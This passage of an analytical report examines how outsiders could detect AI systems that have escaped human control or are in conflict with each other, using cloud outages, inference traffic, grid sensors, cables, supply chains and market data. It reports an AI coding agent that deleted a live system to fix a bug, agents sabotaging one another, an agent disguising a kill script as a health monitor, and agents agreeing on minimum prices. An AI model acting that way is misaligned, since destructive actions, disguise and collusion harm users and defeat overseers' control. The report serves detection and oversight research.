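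The exchange also happened only once and, as with the Wikipedia bots, one reversal is weak evidence of conflict. Neither program tried to override the other again, but that doesn't prove the collision was an accident, because the first deletion had disabled them both. The long delay before the collision is better evidence of an accident, since it explains why an out-of-date plan arrived when it did.

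The following hours would have been more confusing for an outsider. The program that manages Amazon's computers had lost contact with many of them, so customers trying to start new virtual machines received messages about "insufficient capacity" even though the computers were still there. An outsider could have read those messages as a sign that somebody was seizing the computers. When the database came back, the program tried to reconnect to so many machines at once that its attempts expired before it could finish, and it had to start over.

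Later, Amazon's automatic health checks began to alternate between failing and passing because they were testing new machines before the machines' network settings had arrived. The system therefore kept removing working machines from service and putting them back. Someone watching from outside would have seen services repeatedly fail and recover, much as in the turf war between Anthropic's agents. The alternation stopped mattering once engineers switched off the automatic removals, because there was no opponent to work around the change.

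AWS's own timeline isn't precise enough for an investigator to separate cause from effect by putting the failures in order. It lists the database failure as starting at 11:48, but trouble with Redshift, which relies on the database, as starting at 11:47. The company probably measured the two services differently or rounded the times, but an analyst who took the times literally would conclude that the effect came before its cause. Evidence that two systems were attacking each other in turn could easily depend on gaps this small.

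### An outage linked to a coding agent

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes a 13-hour AWS outage in December 2025 that involved an AI coding agent. The agent had a routine bug to fix and decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it. The paper presents this as a case of an AI system causing harm while working as designed. This account leaves open how much of the blame belongs to the agent and how much to whoever allowed it to delete a live system.

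To a customer, this would look the same as a successful attack, because a service disappeared and took hours to return. The record of administrative commands would be far more informative, since it should show one authorised account deleting the system and then starting to rebuild it. The agent's instructions should also contain the bug report. In a continuing fight, one account would usually destroy the system and a different one would restore it, probably several times.

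A single strike by a rival would be harder to rule out, since the attacker might have stolen an authorised account. The rebuilding is useful evidence against this, because an attacker would have little reason to repair the damage. Investigators would also want to know whether any other AI system gained from the outage, for example by taking over the deleted system's computers or customers.

### The traces that Bollinger and colleagues list

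To help outsiders detect AI systems that have escaped human control, Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists and listed 12 observable traces. They rated each trace on how feasible it is to monitor and how much it would help. They don't discuss conflict between AI systems, so the last column of this table is an inference about what each trace could contribute to detecting it.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value | Possible use in detecting a conflict |
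|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, shared by users, in which an AI system manipulates people or refuses to comply | High | High | An agent may mention its opponent |
| Work far more thorough than the task requires, or great skill applied to a trivial goal | High | High | An agent builds elaborate defences around a simple job |
| Traffic to inference providers | Medium | High | Two customers' use rises in turn |
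| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is really doing | Medium | High | An agent presents a kill script as a health monitor |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other machines | Low, or high with regulatory access | High | One system's machines contact the other's |
| Budgets, purchases and regulatory filings that show an institution drifting | High | Medium | Probably little, because these records change slowly |
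| Public code changes, leaked keys and weak software components | High | Medium | Two agents repeatedly reverse each other's changes |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium | Unexplained failures cluster among competitors |
| Information about suppliers' security | Medium | Medium | A shared weakness points to a common cause |
| Statistical fingerprints of agents' infrastructure, such as preferred cloud providers | Medium | Medium | Analysts can link separate incidents to one system |
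| Unusual chains of decisions | Medium | Medium | An agent takes hostile steps that no person approved |
| Continuous activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low | It shows automation but not conflict |

The last trace has a low rating because others can easily mimic such activity. The specialists had more confidence in overly thorough work and in skill out of proportion to its purpose. Both could help detect conflict, though an over-eager agent with no opponent might also produce them.

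Bollinger and colleagues also divide the evidence into open, semi-open and closed tiers. Anyone can collect open traces, such as public code and conversations that users post online. Semi-open traces probably include the records that some security companies sell to subscribers, showing which addresses a domain name has pointed to over time. Closed traces include a model's telemetry and a company's internal logs of requests to the model. Many of the most informative traces are closed, and outsiders can see even less when someone moves an agent from the cloud to their own computers.

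The researchers are probably too optimistic about how much outsiders can do alone. They write that their three priority methods don't depend on cooperation from leading AI developers or national security agencies. But in their table, they rate one of these methods, looking for unexpected connections and copies, as having low feasibility without regulatory access. They also acknowledge that nobody has validated their methods against a confirmed case of lost control.

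### Watching traffic to inference providers

An inference provider is a company whose data centres run AI models for others over the network. Bollinger and colleagues call traffic to these companies "the single most reliable structural detection point currently available." They argue that an agent using a leading model must send it a request for every step of its reasoning. The agent can disguise its files and processes, but it can't avoid these requests without giving up the model. A small number of cloud providers handle the requests, so monitors would only need to watch a few places.

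The method could be especially useful for detecting conflict, because each side would need to think about how to respond to the other. Suppose one customer's agents became unusually active, another customer's agents followed a few minutes later, and the pattern then repeated in both directions. A provider that served both customers could look for this pattern without reading their messages. If the customers used different providers, those providers would have to compare records.

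But the same pattern could arise without a conflict. If two companies depended on AWS, an outage there would cause both companies' agents to start repairs at about the same time, and each repair might then create new errors for the other company. Agents that are cooperating or negotiating would also take turns. The traffic would be much stronger evidence of conflict if one agent's requests regularly increased just after the other had damaged something, but a provider can't see the damage from its usage records alone.

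It's also unclear who would do the watching. Encryption hides the agents' requests from network operators. The providers can see much more, but Bollinger and colleagues note that most companies with access to this evidence aren't looking for AI safety risks. An intruder using stolen access keys would also appear in the provider's records as the legitimate customer.

Monitoring inference traffic would miss some agents. An agent running an openly available model on its own hardware sends no requests to an outside provider, and neither does a developer's agent running in the developer's own data centre. The fight among Mythos 5 agents working on mathematics problems happened inside Anthropic's systems, so anyone monitoring traffic from outside would probably have missed it. Monitoring inference traffic makes sense for providers, who could do it cheaply with records they already hold, but it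 gives the public very little information.

### Failed training runs

A. Nobody mainly predicted that advanced AI projects would start failing without explanation. The most obvious place to look for such failures would be training runs, in which thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to produce a model. If one important part fails, the whole run may have to stop, so engineers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and restart from the latest one.

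Donnellan and colleagues report that AI training sites repeatedly stop and restart their runs because of faulty components, and that the frequency and causes of failures at these sites are "not yet well understood". Customers may not notice when a run stops, because they aren't using the model yet.

A count of interruptions would be a poor indicator of sabotage. Suppose a training cluster has 100,000 parts, each of which fails on average once in ten years, and every failure stops the run. The cluster would have about 27 interruptions a day. If the failures are independent, the daily number would typically vary by about five either way (the square root of 27), so one extra interruption a day caused by a saboteur would not stand out.

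The excess would become clear only slowly. Over 243 days, the engineers would expect 6,561 ordinary interruptions, give or take about 81, and the saboteur would add 243. An excess three times the normal variation would be hard to dismiss as chance, but the run might well have finished by then. Real failures also come in clusters, for example when a cooling system breaks, so the engineers would probably need even longer. They would also need to know the normal rate precisely, although it changes as parts wear out and engineers replace them.

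Failures at several companies around the same time would be more striking, but they could also have a common cause. Donnellan and colleagues describe a worldwide shortage of generators, transformers and other equipment, which has led some data centre owners to buy second-hand parts or use unproven suppliers. They believe this has already contributed to several failures. Builders have also put up some large training sites quickly, with relatively little backup and designs similar to those of cryptocurrency mines, though more recent sites seem better protected. Two rival AI projects could therefore fail in the same month because they bought the same type of transformer.

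The details of a failure would be more informative than the number of failures. When a chip breaks, engineers normally lose only the work done since the last checkpoint, while an attacker trying to eliminate a rival would also try to destroy the checkpoints. If copies at separate sites disappeared within minutes of each other, a hardware fault would be an unlikely cause, but a faulty deletion script with access to all the sites could be responsible.

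Engineers could also move the run to different machines. If the problem follows it, the cause must be the run's software or data, or someone attacking it, because a hardware fault should stay with the old machines. The engineers could then run the same software on a cluster with no outside connections. If the failures stopped there and returned when they reconnected the cluster, outside interference would become a serious possibility, although a faulty network service could produce the same result. Only the developer, perhaps with help from its cloud provider, could carry out these tests.

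## Watching power grids, cables and supply chains

When a training run fails and tens of thousands of chips stop drawing electricity, the power grid reacts at once. Grid operators measure such changes many times a second to prevent blackouts. Their records are attractive to anyone looking for a hidden conflict because they don't depend on what AI companies choose to disclose.

### What grid sensors record

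Generators must supply almost exactly as much power as customers use at every moment. If a large customer suddenly disconnects, the generators speed up slightly and the grid's frequency rises above its normal level, which is 60 cycles a second (60 Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. If a power station fails, the frequency falls. The frequency is nearly the same across a whole connected grid, so a meter plugged into one wall socket can register an event a thousand kilometres away but can't show where it happened. Voltage varies more from place to place, so it gives a better idea of the location.

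Control rooms have traditionally received readings every one to five seconds, which is too slow to follow rapid swings. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) compares two faster kinds of sensor. Phasor measurement units (PMUs) estimate the size and timing of the voltage and current waves, usually 30 to 120 times a second. Fault recorders sample the waves themselves, often thousands of times a second, but most save data only when a disturbance triggers them.

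The two kinds of sensor can give quite different readings for the same event. When power use at a cryptocurrency mine in Texas began to swing in October 2024, PMU data showed about 7.5 swings a second, each of 25 MW, while a fault recorder at the same place showed about 23 a second, each of 50 MW. The PMU reported only 30 times a second, too seldom to follow such fast swings, so they appeared slower, as a spinning wheel can on film. Its filters also suppress fast changes, which made the swings look half as large.

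### Tracing an oscillation to its source

An oscillation is a swing in power or voltage that repeats at a steady rate. Often one faulty machine is driving it, but the largest swings aren't always at that machine, as *A Data-Driven Forced Oscillation Locating Method for Power Systems with Inverter-Based Resources* (2025) shows in one of its test cases. A grid has natural frequencies, and a small disturbance at one of them can cause larger swings in distant equipment than at its source.

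Engineers therefore look for the place that feeds energy into the oscillation. *Identification of Sub/Super-Synchronous Control Interaction Paths Using Dissipative Energy Flow* (2025) gives the usual formula for the energy that enters the grid at one point:

W = ∫ (P dθ + (Q/V) dV)

Here P is the ordinary power flowing in and Q is the reactive power, which moves back and forth without doing work but affects the voltage. V is the size of the voltage wave and θ is its timing. The equipment at that point is a source of the oscillation if W rises on average over each swing, and is absorbing the oscillation if W falls.

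This works well on grids dominated by conventional power stations. On 11 January 2019, power swung back and forth across the whole grid of eastern North America every four seconds for nearly 18 minutes. ISO-NE (2019), which runs New England's grid, reported swings of up to 200 MW. A hotline between control rooms was down and operators at first blamed the wrong source, according to *Oscillation Analysis Webinar* (2019) by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grids. NERC traced the swings to a faulty input to the controls of a single steam turbine in Florida, and they stopped when the plant's operator took the turbine out of service. ISO-NE says its automatic software had correctly located the sources of several hundred other oscillations since 2017.

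The method is less reliable for equipment that connects through power electronics, as wind farms, solar farms and data centres do. *Data-Driven Post-Event Analysis with Real-World Oscillation Data from Denmark* (Chen, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to PMU data from 19 sites during a real oscillation. The method pointed to sites 14 and 15, but the cause was a plant with bad control settings at site 19. A newer statistical method identified site 19 without any information about the grid. The Danish grid company's method left three candidates, and its engineers could choose between them because they knew which new plants were being tested, which outsiders would seldom know.

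Sometimes no method can find the source of a power grid oscillation. Sun (2026) proves in *Identifiability Limits of Forced Oscillation Sources in Power Systems* that engineers can tell two possible sources apart only if they would produce different patterns across the sensors. If a fault at plant A or plant B would make one sensor's reading swing twice as much as another's, with the same timing, the readings fit both plants equally well, because nobody knows in advance how strong the fault is. With a single sensor and a steady oscillation, the readings fit every possible source.

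Sun also shows that investigators can find the right plant without identifying which part of it is responsible. Grid data might therefore lead them to a particular data centre, but they would need its logs to find out which program was involved.

### How data centres disturb the grid in normal running

During training, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls together. Chatterjee and colleagues put the slower part of this rhythm at 0.1 to 1 Hz, or one swing every one to ten seconds, with faster fluctuations on top. E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* reports a NERC warning that the swings can reach hundreds of megawatts. A large, regular oscillation from an AI data centre is therefore usually a sign that training is going well.

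A case from Virginia shows how easily engineers can misread swings in power flow. In July 2025, a power line failed and the flow on a neighbouring line began to swing by 10 to 15 MW every 2.5 seconds. Operators at the utility, Dominion Energy, suspected that the failure had made the grid unstable. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, traced the swings to a 100 MW data centre and found the same pattern in records from before the line failed. The swings had happened to die down shortly before the failure, so the failure looked like their cause. It had only sent the data centre's power along a single route, where the swings were easier to see.

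Mishra and colleagues then examined about a year of data and found that the data centre's oscillations had no fixed frequency. They were mainly at 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024 and later most often at 0.2 Hz, while the 0.4 Hz oscillation appeared only after nearly a year. A baseline from one season would therefore have produced false alarms in the next.

Data centres also disconnect themselves from the grid. On 10 July 2024, a failed part on a Virginia power line led to the loss of about 1,500 MW of demand, all from data centres. According to NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, repeated attempts by automatic switches to put the line back into service caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. Many of the data centres had equipment that counted dips and switched to backup power after three within a minute. About 1,260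 MW left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours.

Another such loss happened in February 2025. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, puts it at about 1,500 MW. NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. The difference of about 300 MW is three times the capacity of the data centre that Mishra and colleagues studied.

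The largest loss so far came on 22 July 2026. In *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), Wharton of PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of the demand on PJM's grid at that moment. According to Dominion's preliminary findings, a wire pulled free of its fitting, apparently because someone hadn't tightened the bolts properly. Data centres drawing about 2,970 MW switched to backup power. With so much less power flowing, the voltage rose, and 67 seconds later another 1,099 MW of load switched too. The grid's frequency reached 60.092 Hz. The data centres returned to grid power within half an hour.

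The voltage records show what connected the two waves. Someone who saw only each site's power use might have thought that an attacker had struck dozens of data centres at once and then hit those still running. Three such events in about two years also give ordinary faults a known base rate in this region, which coordinated AI attacks on data centres lack.

NERC found that grid models could not predict how 77% of the data-centre load it evaluated would respond to a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. In May 2026 NERC issued an alert at its highest level, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), asking grid companies to install fault recorders at data centres. It also asked planners to collect information on what each site is for, such as AI training,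 inference (running finished models) or cryptocurrency mining.

Grid companies don't have to follow the alert's recommendations, but binding rules are coming. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* reports that the federal energy regulator told NERC in July to propose standards by the end of 2026. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to the regulator in November. Wharton expects a minimum standard for staying connected through voltage dips to follow in 2027.

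These measures would also help in looking for hidden conflict. If a site declared as an inference site began to draw power in pulses, as a training run does, its utility would have a reason to ask why.

### What load data could reveal about an AI system

A utility with detailed load data could probably tell when a large training run started, how steadily it ran and when it stopped, but not which model the chips were training or who had ordered the run. In a shared data centre, the meter records the combined power use of many customers, and some owners use batteries to smooth out swings in demand.

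Most fights between AI agents would be far too small to see in power grid data. A server with eight AI chips draws roughly 10 kW at full power, so a thousand of them would have to switch on and off together to produce a 10 MW swing. The agents in Anthropic's sabotage experiment fought over one virtual machine. A fight would have to occupy a large part of a data centre to cause the spikes in grid demand that A. Nobody predicts.

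An attack that stopped a training run would show up in the site's power use, which would drop and lose its rhythm. A broken network switch or the planned end of the run would have the same effect. But a utility could at least check whether the voltage was normal just before the drop. If it was, the cause was probably inside the site. If two competitors' sites had several such drops in turn, and the voltage was normal before each one, investigators would have good reason to ask the owners for their logs.

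### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Shortly after 12:30 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power. Digital Substation reports losses of 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, in a collapse that took about 90 seconds. Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

People suspected a cyberattack within hours, and the Spanish government said it was ruling nothing out. The next day, a judge at Spain's National Court opened an inquiry into possible computer sabotage. On the same day, the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, said it had found no sign of an intrusion into its control systems, but that finding didn't cover the hundreds of power stations that other companies ran. On 17 June, 50 days after the blackout, the government reported that its own investigation, which included a review of computer systems, had found no evidence of a cyberattack.

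A European panel spent much longer on the electrical causes. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, was setting up the panel by 5 May, according to ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025). In *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025), ENTSO-E announced a factual report on 3 October, based on data from power stations, large electricity users and grid companies. The final report appeared on 20 March 2026, nearly 11 months after the blackout.

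ENTSO-E (2026) summarises the cause as many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, and the rapid disconnection of generators in Spain. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) quote the description "perfect storm of multiple factors" and note that the final report confirmed the findings from October. Neither summary lists sabotage among the causes.

The collapse looked suspicious partly because generators at separate sites failed in quick succession. High voltage explains this without an attacker. Power stations disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. If a station was helping to hold the voltage down, the voltage rises further when it disconnects, and the next station disconnects too.

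But electrical measurements alone could not have ruled out sabotage. If an attacker had secretly changed the voltage at which the stations disconnected, the sensors might have recorded much the same collapse. An attacker may also falsify the readings, as the Stuxnet malware did at an Iranian nuclear plant. Investigators also had to look for intrusions in the computer systems, so Red Eléctrica's statement after one day could only be provisional.

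If investigators suspected AI systems of causing a blackout, they would probably need at least as long. They would also have to examine the AI companies' logs, which no energy regulator currently has a routine way to demand.

### Submarine cables

Submarine cables carry nearly all data traffic between continents. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, counts roughly 150 to 200 cable faults a year and attributes 70 to 80% of them to accidents with fishing gear and anchors. At 200 a year, a fault occurs somewhere in the world about every 44 hours, so a fault on the same day as a suspicious AI outage could easily be a coincidence.

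Engineers can locate a break in an undersea cable within hours by sending a pulse of light along the fibre and timing the reflection. Light travels about 200,000 km a second in glass, so a reflection that returns after two milliseconds comes from a break 200 km away. Most large ships broadcast their positions, so investigators can often quickly identify the ship that was above the break at the time.

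Proving that the crew acted deliberately is much harder, as three cases from the Baltic Sea show:

- In November 2024, two data cables failed within about a day, and suspicion fell on a Chinese ship, the *Yi Peng 3*. Sweden's accident investigators reported in April 2025 that they could not establish whether its crew had dragged the anchor on purpose.
- On 25 December 2024, the tanker *Eagle S* damaged a power cable and four data cables in the Gulf of Finland. Finnish officers boarded it within hours, and prosecutors charged the captain and two officers. In October 2025, the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case because it found that Finland had no jurisdiction.
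- In January 2025, Swedish authorities seized the *Vezhen* after damage to a cable between Sweden and Latvia. About a week later, the prosecutor concluded that bad weather, poor equipment and poor seamanship had caused the damage.

In all three cases, investigators had a suspect ship within days, but none of these proceedings established sabotage.

An AI system is more likely to attack the equipment or software at the ends of a cable than to drag an anchor across it. After such an attack, a light pulse sent down the fibre would show that it was intact. That would rule out anchor damage, but a faulty software update could still have caused the failure.

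### Supply chains

An AI system trying to weaken a rival over months might delay the rival's supply of chips or electrical transformers, for example by altering orders or causing faults at a factory. Economists measure supply delays, but mainly to track whole economies.

One common measure comes from monthly surveys of purchasing managers. S&P Global, which runs many of these surveys, asks companies whether their suppliers have delivered faster, slower or at the same speed as the month before. It then calculates an index:

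index = percentage answering "faster" + half the percentage answering "the same"

A reading of 50 means no change overall, and a lower reading means longer delays. Suppose a survey covers 400 manufacturers, four of which buy AI chips. If all four change their answer from "the same" to "slower", the index falls only half a point. It often moves more than that from month to month, so nobody would notice.

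The Federal Reserve Bank of New York combines survey answers of this kind with shipping and air freight costs in its Global Supply Chain Pressure Index, which measures how far conditions are from their historical average. The index is useful for events like the pandemic, when deliveries slowed in many industries at once, but combining more industries and countries makes a disruption to one company even harder to find. The bank publishes the index monthly, so a disruption may take several weeks to show up.

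Shipping indexes can come out faster, but they often cover the wrong goods. The Baltic Dry Index is published every working day, but it tracks the cost of hiring ships for cargoes such as coal, iron ore and grain. AI chips, which are light and valuable, usually travel by air.

Power equipment takes so long to deliver that even the buyer may not notice a disruption. A large transformer often takes two years or more to arrive, so a deliberate six-week delay would add less than 6% to the wait. Given the current transformer shortage, described by Donnellan and colleagues, the buyer would probably blame the manufacturer's backlog.

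Records of individual orders would be much better evidence. If a supplier repeatedly delivered late to one AI developer but on time to its competitors, the developer could ask the supplier for its production schedule and any changes to it. The delays might still have an innocent cause, such as a competitor paying for priority. Suppliers and buyers rarely publish these records, so outsiders would have to look for signs of shortages in memory and chip prices instead.

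### How the signals compare

The table ranks these signals by how well they could distinguish a conflict from ordinary causes, best first. The order is a judgement, since nobody has tested any of them on a known conflict between AI systems. The signals with the widest coverage are mostly near the bottom because they combine too many unrelated events.

| Signal | Speed | Coverage | Power to discriminate |
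|---|---|---|---|
| Records of individual orders | Days to months | One supplier or buyer, usually private | Moderate: they can show that delays affect only one competitor |
| Fault recorders at data centres | Thousandths of a second, though collecting the data takes longer | Only sites with recorders | Moderate: they show whether a voltage dip came before a loss of demand |
| Cable tests and ship positions | Hours | Most submarine cables and large ships | Moderate for the physical cause, low for intent |
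| PMU networks | Fractions of a second | Much of the high-voltage grid | Low to moderate: they can often locate a source but not explain it |
| A data centre's total power use | Seconds | One site, usually visible only to its owner and utility | Low: it shows that work stopped but not why |
| Grid frequency | About a second | A whole connected grid, and open to anyone | Very low: it registers only large events and gives no location |
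| Delivery-time and shipping indexes | A day to several weeks | Whole industries or economies | Almost none for an attack on one company |

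## Watching financial markets and the price of computing

Suppliers' order records are usually private, but anyone can look up share prices and the hourly price of renting an AI chip. A hidden conflict could affect both. Investors might sell shares in a company whose services kept failing, and two AI systems competing for processors might drive up the cost of renting them. But a price combines the decisions of many buyers and sellers, so an analyst can seldom infer from it what any one of them knew.

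### Measuring an abnormal price move

Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much of a share's movement the wider market explains. They compare the share's daily returns (percentage changes in price) with the market's, usually over several months ending before the event. This gives a market model:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here β measures how strongly the share tends to move with the market, and α is its average return when the market is flat. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return. Economists divide it by the standard deviation of the share's past abnormal returns, which measures how much those returns normally vary.

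Suppose a cloud company has an α of 0 and a β of 1.5, and its abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. One day the market falls 1% and the company's shares fall 7.5%. The model predicts a fall of 1.5%, so the abnormal return is −6%, or three standard deviations. If abnormal returns followed a bell curve, a move at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 370 trading days, but such moves are more common in real markets.

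Slow damage is harder to see. If the same share lost an unexplained 1% a day for five days, the total loss would be about 5%. The standard deviation over five days is about 4.5% (2% × √5), so the loss would be well within the range of ordinary bad weeks.

An event study normally starts with a known event, such as a merger announcement, and measures how investors responded. Someone looking for a hidden conflict would have to start with a price move and search for its cause, which makes it much easier to settle on the wrong one. Even very large moves usually have a public explanation. On 27 January 2025, shares in the chip designer Nvidia fell about 17% while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 1.5%. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had released a strong model and reported a low training cost.

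### Why prices move together

If shares in three rival AI companies all fell abnormally on the same afternoon, the most likely cause would be news about their industry. The market model removes only the effect of the whole market, so a new export rule for AI chips would still cause abnormal returns for all three. Analysts can add an industry index to the model, but this would also remove part of the effect of any conflict that hurt the whole industry.

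Prices sometimes move together too quickly for people to be reacting to news. In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) found eight sudden price falls within one second on 10 December 2008, in the shares of six energy companies. One program selling a basket of energy shares could have caused all eight.

Shared holdings can have the same effect over several days. In August 2007, several funds that traded by computer lost heavily although the overall market moved little. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo suggested that one fund had sold its holdings in a hurry, which lowered the prices of shares that similar funds also owned and led those funds to sell too. In their account, the losses spread as they might if the funds were attacking one another, but each fund was only trying to reduce its own risk.

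AI adds another cause, because traders using the same model may make the same decision, much as Anthropic's programming agents chose the same branch name. When the company asked each agent in another group to create something impressive, more than half built either a program for drawing realistic images or a compiler that could compile itself, even though the agents could talk to one another.

Another experiment used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do worse if everyone does it. Although the agents could communicate, they settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another simultaneously, which sharply reduced their rewards. If trading agents did this, an observer would see several parties start to harm one another at once. That timing would suggest that no agent moved first, though the observer might still assume that one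 had attacked.

Agents can also avoid a conflict that their instructions seem to encourage. In Anthropic's pricing game, the profit-seeking agents could all buy the product at a wholesale price of 10. In the textbook version of this game, sellers undercut one another until the price falls almost to cost. But in the first round of Anthropic's game, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and the agents soon agreed on minimum prices. Prices that move together are therefore poor evidence of conflict, and with AI sellers they may well mean that competition has stopped.

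### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share indexes that were already down more than 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The country's futures and securities regulators gave their explanation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures tied to the S&P 500) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began selling them to one another.

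According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about 49% of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts. The fund's program sold faster when trading volume rose, so this activity would have sped up its selling. At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed. Other markets took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

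Records of individual accounts suggest that the crash resulted from a large sale that the fastest traders could not absorb. The price and volume data alone would also fit a fight between programs, which traded with one another at great speed, gained almost nothing and did a lot of collateral damage. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used records that identified the buyer and seller in every E-mini trade. It found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash much as they had on the three days before. Those traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

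The five-second pause gave buyers time to return, which was enough to stop the fall. This is also evidence against an attack, because a program trying to push the price down would probably have started selling again when trading resumed.

Even records this good left some questions unanswered. The data firm Nanex argued that the fund's program never sent orders for immediate sale, but a later study that Kirilenko and colleagues cite found that half of its orders were. After a similar crash in US government bonds in October 2014, investigators again had data on individual participants, but *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* quotes their conclusion that the data showed no "clear, single cause". An unexplained crash is therefore weak evidence of hidden activity.

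### Price jumps too fast for people

Much smaller crashes happen every day. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds, with at least ten consecutive price changes in the same direction. They found 18,520, at least a dozen per trading day. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* gives a similar rate for a later period and notes that many traders have stopped tracking these events because there are so many.

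Johnson and colleagues attribute sudden price jumps to crowding, where many trading programs use the same strategy. In their model, each trader looks at whether the last m price changes were up or down and chooses among 2^(m+1) possible strategies. Very fast programs have to be simple, so m is small. If m is 3, there are only 16 strategies, and 160 programs would average ten to a strategy. Programs with the same strategy would buy or sell together without any coordination, causing the jumps. Human traders bring more variety, but they can't react in under about a second. In this model, the jumps occur without any program attacking another.

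*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) offers a rival explanation based on the rules for routing orders. American rules generally protect only the best price displayed on each exchange. A trader in a hurry can use an intermarket sweep order, which trades on one exchange immediately as long as the trader also sends orders for the best-priced shares elsewhere. The rest of a large order can then trade at worse and worse prices on that exchange while better prices remain available on others.

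Golub and colleagues studied 5,140 of these events from four volatile months and found that sweep orders started 67.85% of them. In one, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds over 58 trades, and the last 57 carried the sweep order mark. The mark shows how a trader routed an order but not why, so a hostile program could use sweep orders too. The researchers also couldn't classify 1,414 of the events, and a few events caused by a conflict would be very hard to find among so many.

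Other evidence supports the view that large orders matter more than programs reacting to one another. Braun and colleagues examined 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008. In nearly 60%, a single order moved the price by at least 0.5%. Their data recorded times only to the nearest second, which limits what they could establish about the sequence of events. Their test would still be useful for filtering out events caused mostly by one order, which are poor candidates because a fight requires actions by at least two parties.

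The number of events also varies greatly. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) counted 526 among 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. On 28 January 2021 alone there were 492, of which 444 were in American Airlines. The shares were in a short squeeze, in which a rising price forces investors who had bet on a fall to buy, pushing the price higher. The busiest day of 2014 had only 33 events, so an alarm calibrated to that year would have gone off during the squeeze for ordinary reasons.

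Henrichs and colleagues found that most events came just after the main trading session opened or closed, and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened beforehand. They conclude that the usual cause is a brief shortage of orders, often because traders have cancelled theirs. An analyst would therefore need separate baselines for each time of day and for calm and volatile markets. The researchers say they would need complete order records to examine the mechanism properly.

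### What financial authorities want to monitor

International bodies have proposed collecting more information about AI in finance, mainly to find shared weaknesses. In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund recommended that authorities map how financial firms depend on the same data, models and technology, and review the automatic trading halts meant to stop a crash from spreading. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the largest economies, published a report on how authorities could monitor firms' use of AI and their reliance on a few suppliers.

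In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that an AI trading system might learn that it profits from market stress and then act to cause more of it. This would harm the market as a whole, but would not necessarily involve conflict with another AI system.

A map of shared models would still help anyone investigating a suspected conflict. If five firms sold the same shares in the same second, investigators could use the map to check quickly whether all five used the same model. They would then need precisely timed records of the firms' orders to see whether each program had reacted to the others or only to the same news.

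### Bidding wars between Ethereum bots

Some trading programs compete openly on Ethereum, a public ledger where people trade digital currencies through small programs called smart contracts. Traders can pay a higher fee to have a transaction processed sooner, and bots use this to beat one another to a profitable trade. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) calls these contests priority gas auctions, after "gas", Ethereum's unit of computing work.

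In November 2018, someone offered to buy an obscure token at ten times its market price, probably because of a typing error. Whoever sold to them first would make about $267. Two bots competed to be first by repeatedly outbidding each other on the transaction fee. One submitted 42 bids in 13.4 seconds and the other 43 bids in 12.1 seconds. The winning bid went in within five seconds, by which time the fee rate had risen from about 25 units to 134. The bots kept bidding for almost nine more seconds, reaching a rate of 8,856, probably because the result hadn't reached them yet. The winner paid a fee of about $5.

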